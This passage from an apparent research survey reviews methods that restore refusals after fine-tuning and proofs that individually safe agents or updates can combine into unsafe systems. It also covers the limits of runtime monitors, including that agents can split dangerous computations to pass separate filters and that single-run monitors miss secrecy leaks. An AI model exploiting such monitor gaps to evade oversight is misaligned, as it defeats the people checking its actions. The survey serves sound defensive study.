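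In one experiment in *Safe LoRA*, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to summarise conversations on data that included some harmful examples. With an ordinary adapter, it failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests. Replacing the update in 11% of the layers reduced this to 9%. The summarisation score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, still well above the 34 measured before fine-tuning. In another experiment, all the training data were harmful and the method modified every layer. The failure rate fell from 96% to 3%, but the method may have removed nearly the whole update, because the repaired model closely matched the original in both safety and general quality.

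Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but train a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe responses. In each layer that fails the test, they replace the update with a weighted average of the two adapters' updates. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on the DirectHarm test set and accuracy on GSM8K, the fine-tuning task.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
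|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful responses than the original, so part of the benefit must come from the extra safety training in the second adapter, not only from undoing the damage.

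Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspect parts of an update instead of replacing whole layers. For each weight matrix, they use V to identify the main input directions and the main output directions that alignment changed. This splits each update into four parts, depending on whether its inputs and outputs lie in those directions. They keep the part that matches on both sides and multiply each of the others by

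γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref),

where E is the squared size of the part. E_ref is the squared size of the matching part plus 5% of the total for all four parts. A part as large as this reference shrinks by half. Even an update that lies entirely outside the alignment directions keeps about 5% of its size, so the method never removes a harmful component completely.

Two models were fine-tuned on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests each version failed to refuse, followed by its instruction-following score.

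| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 / 73.6 | 2.5 / 76.5 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 / 80.9 | 4.0 / 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, possibly because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues left its similarity threshold at the default value. They used a list of phrases to identify refusals and did not check whether the other responses were harmful.

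The methods above repair one adapter at a time. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) built SafeGene, a safety adapter that developers can reuse on many fine-tuned versions of the same model. They first weaken a copy of a safe model, then train an adapter that makes the copy behave like the original. They keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. For each new fine-tuned model, they use a few examples to adjust a single number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer.

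Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5 points. Task accuracy hardly changed. But the rates of harmful responses remained high. When Llama-3-8B was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, for example, SafeGene lowered the rate on one test only from 49% to 48%.

### Does a safety subspace exist?

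Safe LoRA and CSULoRA assume that alignment training changes weights in directions specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models and found no evidence for it. Keeping only the part of a mathematics update that lay in the main alignment directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Doing the same with a harmful update also caused more harm. Any change in the alignment directions seems to have a large effect.

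They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. For Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 61% to 73%, and the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.47 to 1.99. A filter based on half the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69. A filter based on random directions did about as well, with 64% accuracy and a score of 1.57. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, filtering with them should have given a much better trade-off than filtering with random ones.

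Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly, since a safety subspace might still exist somewhere else. The update from safety training overlapped most with the one from mathematics training, although harmful training would be expected to share its directions because the two have opposite effects on refusals. Similarly, the models' internal activity on harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with their activity on mathematics problems than with their activity on other harmful prompts.

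These results weaken the explanation for why the repair methods work, but they don't show that the methods fail. SafeMERGE adds new safety training, which could help even if its similarity test picked layers no better than chance. Comparing SafeMERGE with a version that picks the same number of layers at random would show how much the test contributes. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge the objection and describe CSULoRA as a practical correction, not a guarantee.

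Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread across many weights, but argue that a change of coordinates can concentrate it. They run harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and record the input to each layer. The main directions of variation in these inputs form the columns of a matrix U, and the layer's weights W become WU in the new coordinates. This leaves the model unchanged because U is a reversible rotation. They then freeze the 10% of new coordinates to which refusals are most sensitive and fine-tune the rest.

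In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning left Llama-2-7B with a failure rate of 54%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack. Freezing 10% of the weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 34%, and freezing half reduced it to 18%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 15%. The new coordinates mattered less in another experiment, with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where choosing the frozen weights by their importance to safety cut the failure rate from 20.8% to 9.2% in the original coordinates. Changing coordinates lowered it to 6.9%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 40.4% to 39.0%.

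Kim and colleagues compute the coordinates once and keep them fixed throughout fine-tuning, which could become a weakness if the important directions move. Changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones, and under the curvature account of lost safety, fine-tuning gradually turns towards directions it barely touched at first. The experiments show that fixed coordinates can help over a few rounds of training, but they don't show that the coordinates would remain accurate after many successive updates.

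### When a good average hides failures

Another way to preserve refusals is to limit the damage during fine-tuning. Many methods add the average loss of safety to the training objective, but Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a good average can hide failures on many prompts. They measure the degradation on each safety example as

Δℓ = log p_before(safe response) − log p_after(safe response).

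Average degradation can stay within a limit even when some prompts degrade unacceptably. Suppose the average may be at most μ, and a degradation above τ on any one prompt is unacceptable. If a fraction α of the prompts degrade by slightly more than τ and the others are unchanged, the average is only slightly more than ατ, so it can still be within the limit when ατ < μ. With μ = 0.1, for example, 5% of prompts could degrade by 2, which makes their safe responses about seven times less likely. If other prompts improve, even more can fail within the same limit.

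Entesari and Fazlyab therefore use a chance constraint, which requires that at most a fraction α of the safety examples degrade by more than τ. Counting failures gives no useful gradient for training, so they replace the count with a smooth upper bound. In the experiments, this bound is the average of

max(1 + β(Δℓ − τ), 0).

With the main settings, τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 5%, the expression simplifies to max(10Δℓ, 0). The constraint then limits the average degradation, counting improvements as zero, to 0.005. In practice, the method therefore enforces the chance constraint by limiting an average, and the limit is strict enough to guarantee that no more than 5% of the examples fail.

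At each training step, the method checks whether the planned change would use up the remaining margin too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this, using the same rule as the control barrier functions for robots. The guarantee holds for exact gradients and continuous changes. In practice, training estimates gradients from small batches and moves in discrete steps, so it can violate the constraint. Even without these errors, the guarantee would cover only the 5,000 examples in the safety dataset.

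The researchers gave three models additional safety training, then fine-tuned them on data, half of it harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | After safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 35.8 / 13.5 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
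| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 77.8 / 17.3 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The chance constraint kept harmful responses close to their level before fine-tuning and allowed some improvement in mathematics. Safe LoRA also kept them low, but its models learned almost no mathematics, which again suggests that it can remove most of an update. Before fine-tuning, however, the additional safety training had raised the rate of harmful responses from 43% to 55% in the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% in Llama, so the constraint preserved models that were less safe than the ones their developers had released.

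A chance constraint also applies only to the model that training produces, not to models with nearby weights. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model separately, and each update causes a degradation of 0.06 on every safety example, which is within the threshold of 0.1. If someone adds the two updates together and their effects add up, the degradation is 0.12 and every example fails.

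## Is there a general proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole?

Yes, because a single counterexample is enough to prove it. The two weight updates that were harmless separately but harmful together are a counterexample for neural networks, and two papers from 2026 give similar examples for AI agents that use tools. Neither paper rules out guarantees that restrict what the parts may do once combined.

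### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Cosimo Spera, March 2026) describes an AI system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database. Rules specify which capabilities lead to others, and a rule applies only when all its input capabilities are present. In one example, an agent can book a flight only after it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements.

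The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by firing rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. The theorem states that two sets can each be safe when their union is not. Its proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f.

Suppose f is forbidden. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can reach f, but the two agents together can. This can't happen if every rule has a single input, because any chain of rules leading to f would then start from one capability, and the agent that had it could reach f alone.

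Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), restates the theorem as a one-line program in Datalog, a language for logical rules. It also claims that any system with joint rules will have this problem. That claim is too broad, because a joint rule is harmless if its output never leads to anything forbidden.

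Spera also has a commercial interest in the proposed remedy, which is to compute closures for whole systems. A footnote discloses a provisional patent on the method. That interest doesn't affect the proof, which a reader can check in a minute.

### How hard is it to check a whole group?

A developer can check a particular group of agents by pooling their capabilities and computing the closure. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. In the follow-up, Spera notes that the problem is P-complete, which means it can be solved quickly on one computer but is probably hard to speed up by dividing the work among many.

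Two of the other mathematical claims in *Safety is Non-Compositional* are wrong. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. They are useful because a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include such a set. According to the paper, deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. But a simple, fast method is to compute the closure of the whole set and then recompute it with each capability left out in turn, which takes eleven quick calculations for a set of ten capabilities.

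Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow because there may be many of them. If f requires twenty ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal unsafe sets of sources.

The other faulty claim is that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never brings more new capabilities than adding it to a smaller set. The three-capability example contradicts this, because adding u₂ to an empty set brings one new capability, but adding it to a set that contains u₁ brings two, u₂ and f. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

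### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. Each trajectory records the steps in a task that uses several tools. Of the 900, 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand. The two labellers agreed well, but their agreement doesn't rule out a systematic error in the rule. TaskBench came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more collections, but the paper contains no results for them.

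The 42.6% figure measures how often tools depend on each other, not how often their combination is dangerous. Most joint dependencies may be as harmless as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The paper also reports that when tools finished at different times, a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. The follow-up describes these errors as safe sets whose union reached something forbidden, but the original experiment did not measure that.

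### Can a list of approved agents guarantee safe groups?

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, by Franco and Gershenson, considers agents that can send each other messages. Suppose there are two senders and two receivers. Sender 1 sends only the number 1, and sender 2 sends only the number 2. Receiver 1 does something dangerous if it gets a 1 and otherwise stops, while receiver 2 does the same for a 2. Every agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

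Now suppose someone has a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both its members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. The same is true of sender 2 and receiver 1. Sender 1 and receiver 1 are then both on the list, but they are dangerous together, so no such list can exist.

Franco and Gershenson conclude that the safety of a system can't follow from the safety of its individual agents. But the proof about lists rules out only a list that approves every safe pair and no unsafe ones. A stricter list can still guarantee safety. For example, a list of only the two senders does this, because neither ever does anything dangerous, but it excludes some safe pairs.

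Another option is to check the whole group. Franco and Gershenson prove that this is possible in principle if every agent has limited memory and every tool has a time limit, because a simulation must eventually stop or repeat itself. But as with joint shields, each added agent multiplies the number of states, so a complete simulation is usually impractical.

### What separate checks can still establish

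In both counterexamples, the safety check covers what a part does alone, but the danger depends on what it does with a partner. A constraint that applies to each part, whatever it is combined with, can avoid this problem. In Spera's example, a developer could approve only agents without u₂. Any group of approved agents would then also lack u₂ and could never reach f. With more rules, the developer would ban at least one capability from every minimal unsafe set. But then nobody could use the banned capabilities, even for harmless purposes.

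The constraint can also be enforced at run time. Franco and Gershenson call a group unsafe if any member asks to run a dangerous program. If every agent has a filter that blocks all such requests, no message from another agent can make the group unsafe in this sense. They prove that no filter can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some harmless ones. But a filter that allows only a few known programs can block all the dangerous ones, provided that none of the allowed programs can run others. Even then, agents could divide a dangerous computation into parts that their separate filters would each allow.

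Guarantees of this kind therefore need a proof that the local constraints together imply the global one, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. The shields for the line of cars met this condition, so they don't contradict Spera's theorem.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a probabilistic version for a single agent. In their example, a language model plans a care robot's visits to several rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules, the second checks whether current conditions allow it, and the third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 99% whenever the earlier ones do, all three hold with probability 0.99³,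 or about 97%.

This calculation is simple, but the probabilities are hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues list several open problems, including how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's records when the recorded steps are not independent, and how to keep the estimates valid as conditions change. They have not yet extended the method to several agents, which is the case both counterexamples address.

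### Rules about one run and rules that compare runs

Some safety requirements are hard to enforce even for a single agent, because no single run can violate them. By contrast, a single run can break most of the hard constraints in the earlier sections, and a monitor can often prevent this using only a record of that run, as with the daily limit on an agent's money transfers.

Checking secrecy usually requires comparing runs of a system. For example, to find out whether a system's public output reveals a secret input, we have to check whether a different secret would have changed the output. Requirements that compare runs are called hyperproperties, a term that *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) traces to Clarkson and Schneider in 2008.

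Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this to an assistant that schedules meetings. It may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user has the same free slots in two runs, but a busy slot is a confidential job interview in one and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Wednesday in the second, its choice may reveal the reason. Either offer would be perfectly acceptable on its own. The rule is:

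if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both.

A monitor limited to one run provably can't enforce this rule without false alarms. A system that only ever produced that one run would comply, because no second run could contradict it. Any run the monitor stopped could therefore have come from a compliant system, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never stop anything. A monitor could prevent leaks by blocking every offer the assistant makes after reading a private calendar entry, but the assistant would then be of little use.

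Comparing two runs is not always enough either. An assistant that picks a free slot at random may offer different slots in the two runs without revealing anything. To distinguish this from a leak, a monitor needs many runs and a statistical test, and the test can still be wrong.

Switching between policies can also leak a secret, even when it preserves hard constraints. Suppose one assistant always offers the earliest free slot and another always offers the latest. Neither reveals why the user is busy. But if a router uses the first assistant when the user has an interview and the second otherwise, the offered slot reveals whether the user has an interview. A router that chose by coin toss would not cause this leak.

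### Enforcing rules that compare runs

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) study components that correct a system's output instead of stopping the system. Stopping often doesn't protect secrecy, because the stop itself can reveal information. By contrast, an agent can always obey the rules about emails and payments by doing nothing.

If a fixed number of runs happen side by side, the enforcer can treat them as one large system and solve a game, much as a shield does. The computation needed to prepare the enforcer rises extremely quickly with the number of runs. In one test, the enforcer had to make sure that a program treated two processes alike. Preparing it took 313 seconds for two runs and did not finish within two hours for more than two. Once ready, it handled 10,000 steps in about 0.15 seconds.

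The problem is harder when runs follow one another. A fitness tracker might upload heart rates every day under a rule that any two days' uploads must match if the wearer's activity was the same. This rule hides unusual values. The enforcer can't change Monday's upload on Tuesday, so a poor choice on Monday may leave it with no acceptable output later. Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every rule of this general type, whether a suitable enforcer exists. They offer a weaker guarantee that the enforcer will complete the current run correctly if it can, though it may then be unable to do so for the next one.

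Limiting the information a component receives is often easier. If the part of the scheduling assistant that chooses a slot receives only the request and the list of free slots, its choice can't depend on the reasons for the busy ones. The developer can then replace that part with any other policy, as long as nothing else passes those reasons to it.

### Carrying evidence from parts to systems

Even without a proof, developers need to track what their tests of each part imply for the whole. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) proposes attaching a machine-readable record to every dataset, model and tool. The record lists a safety property, the method used to measure it, the result, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which it holds. Rules would then calculate new records as developers combine the parts, and an automatic check would block the release of any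 system that doesn't meet the safety requirements.

In a worked example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. Its developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, and the rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This is correct for the collection of documents. The chatbot's answers could be less accurate, for example if most users ask about topics that only the new documents cover.

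Another rule covers two models that vote on an answer. It gives the combined system the lower of their robustness scores, so models with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get a combined score of 0.6. Zhao describes this as conservative, but the score may be too high. Suppose the scores are the shares of attacks that each model withstands, and the system is right only when both models are. The first fails on 20% of attacks and the second on 40%, so if they fail on different attacks, the system withstands only 40%.

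Zhao leaves engineers to choose the rules and does not prove that the rules are sound. The framework therefore works only if someone already knows how each property behaves when parts are combined. In Spera's example, if the rule were to take the lower of the two agents' safety scores, the pair would pass, because each agent is completely safe alone. Computing the closure of their pooled capabilities would be a better rule, but only if the developers had listed every relevant joint dependency.

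Some of the rules do require new evidence. If a simple check finds no personal information in a dataset, Zhao does not treat this as proof that a model trained on it will keep data private. The model needs a separate test of how much it has memorised. Another rule makes one claim depend on others. For example, a chatbot counts as truthful only if its documents are accurate and it retrieves the right ones often enough.

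The framework also keeps testing the system after release. In the example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% because users start asking about topics that its documents cover poorly. This exceeds the 4% limit, so the system automatically restores an earlier version. This monitoring can catch a failure that the rules for combining evidence missed, but only after some users have received wrong answers.
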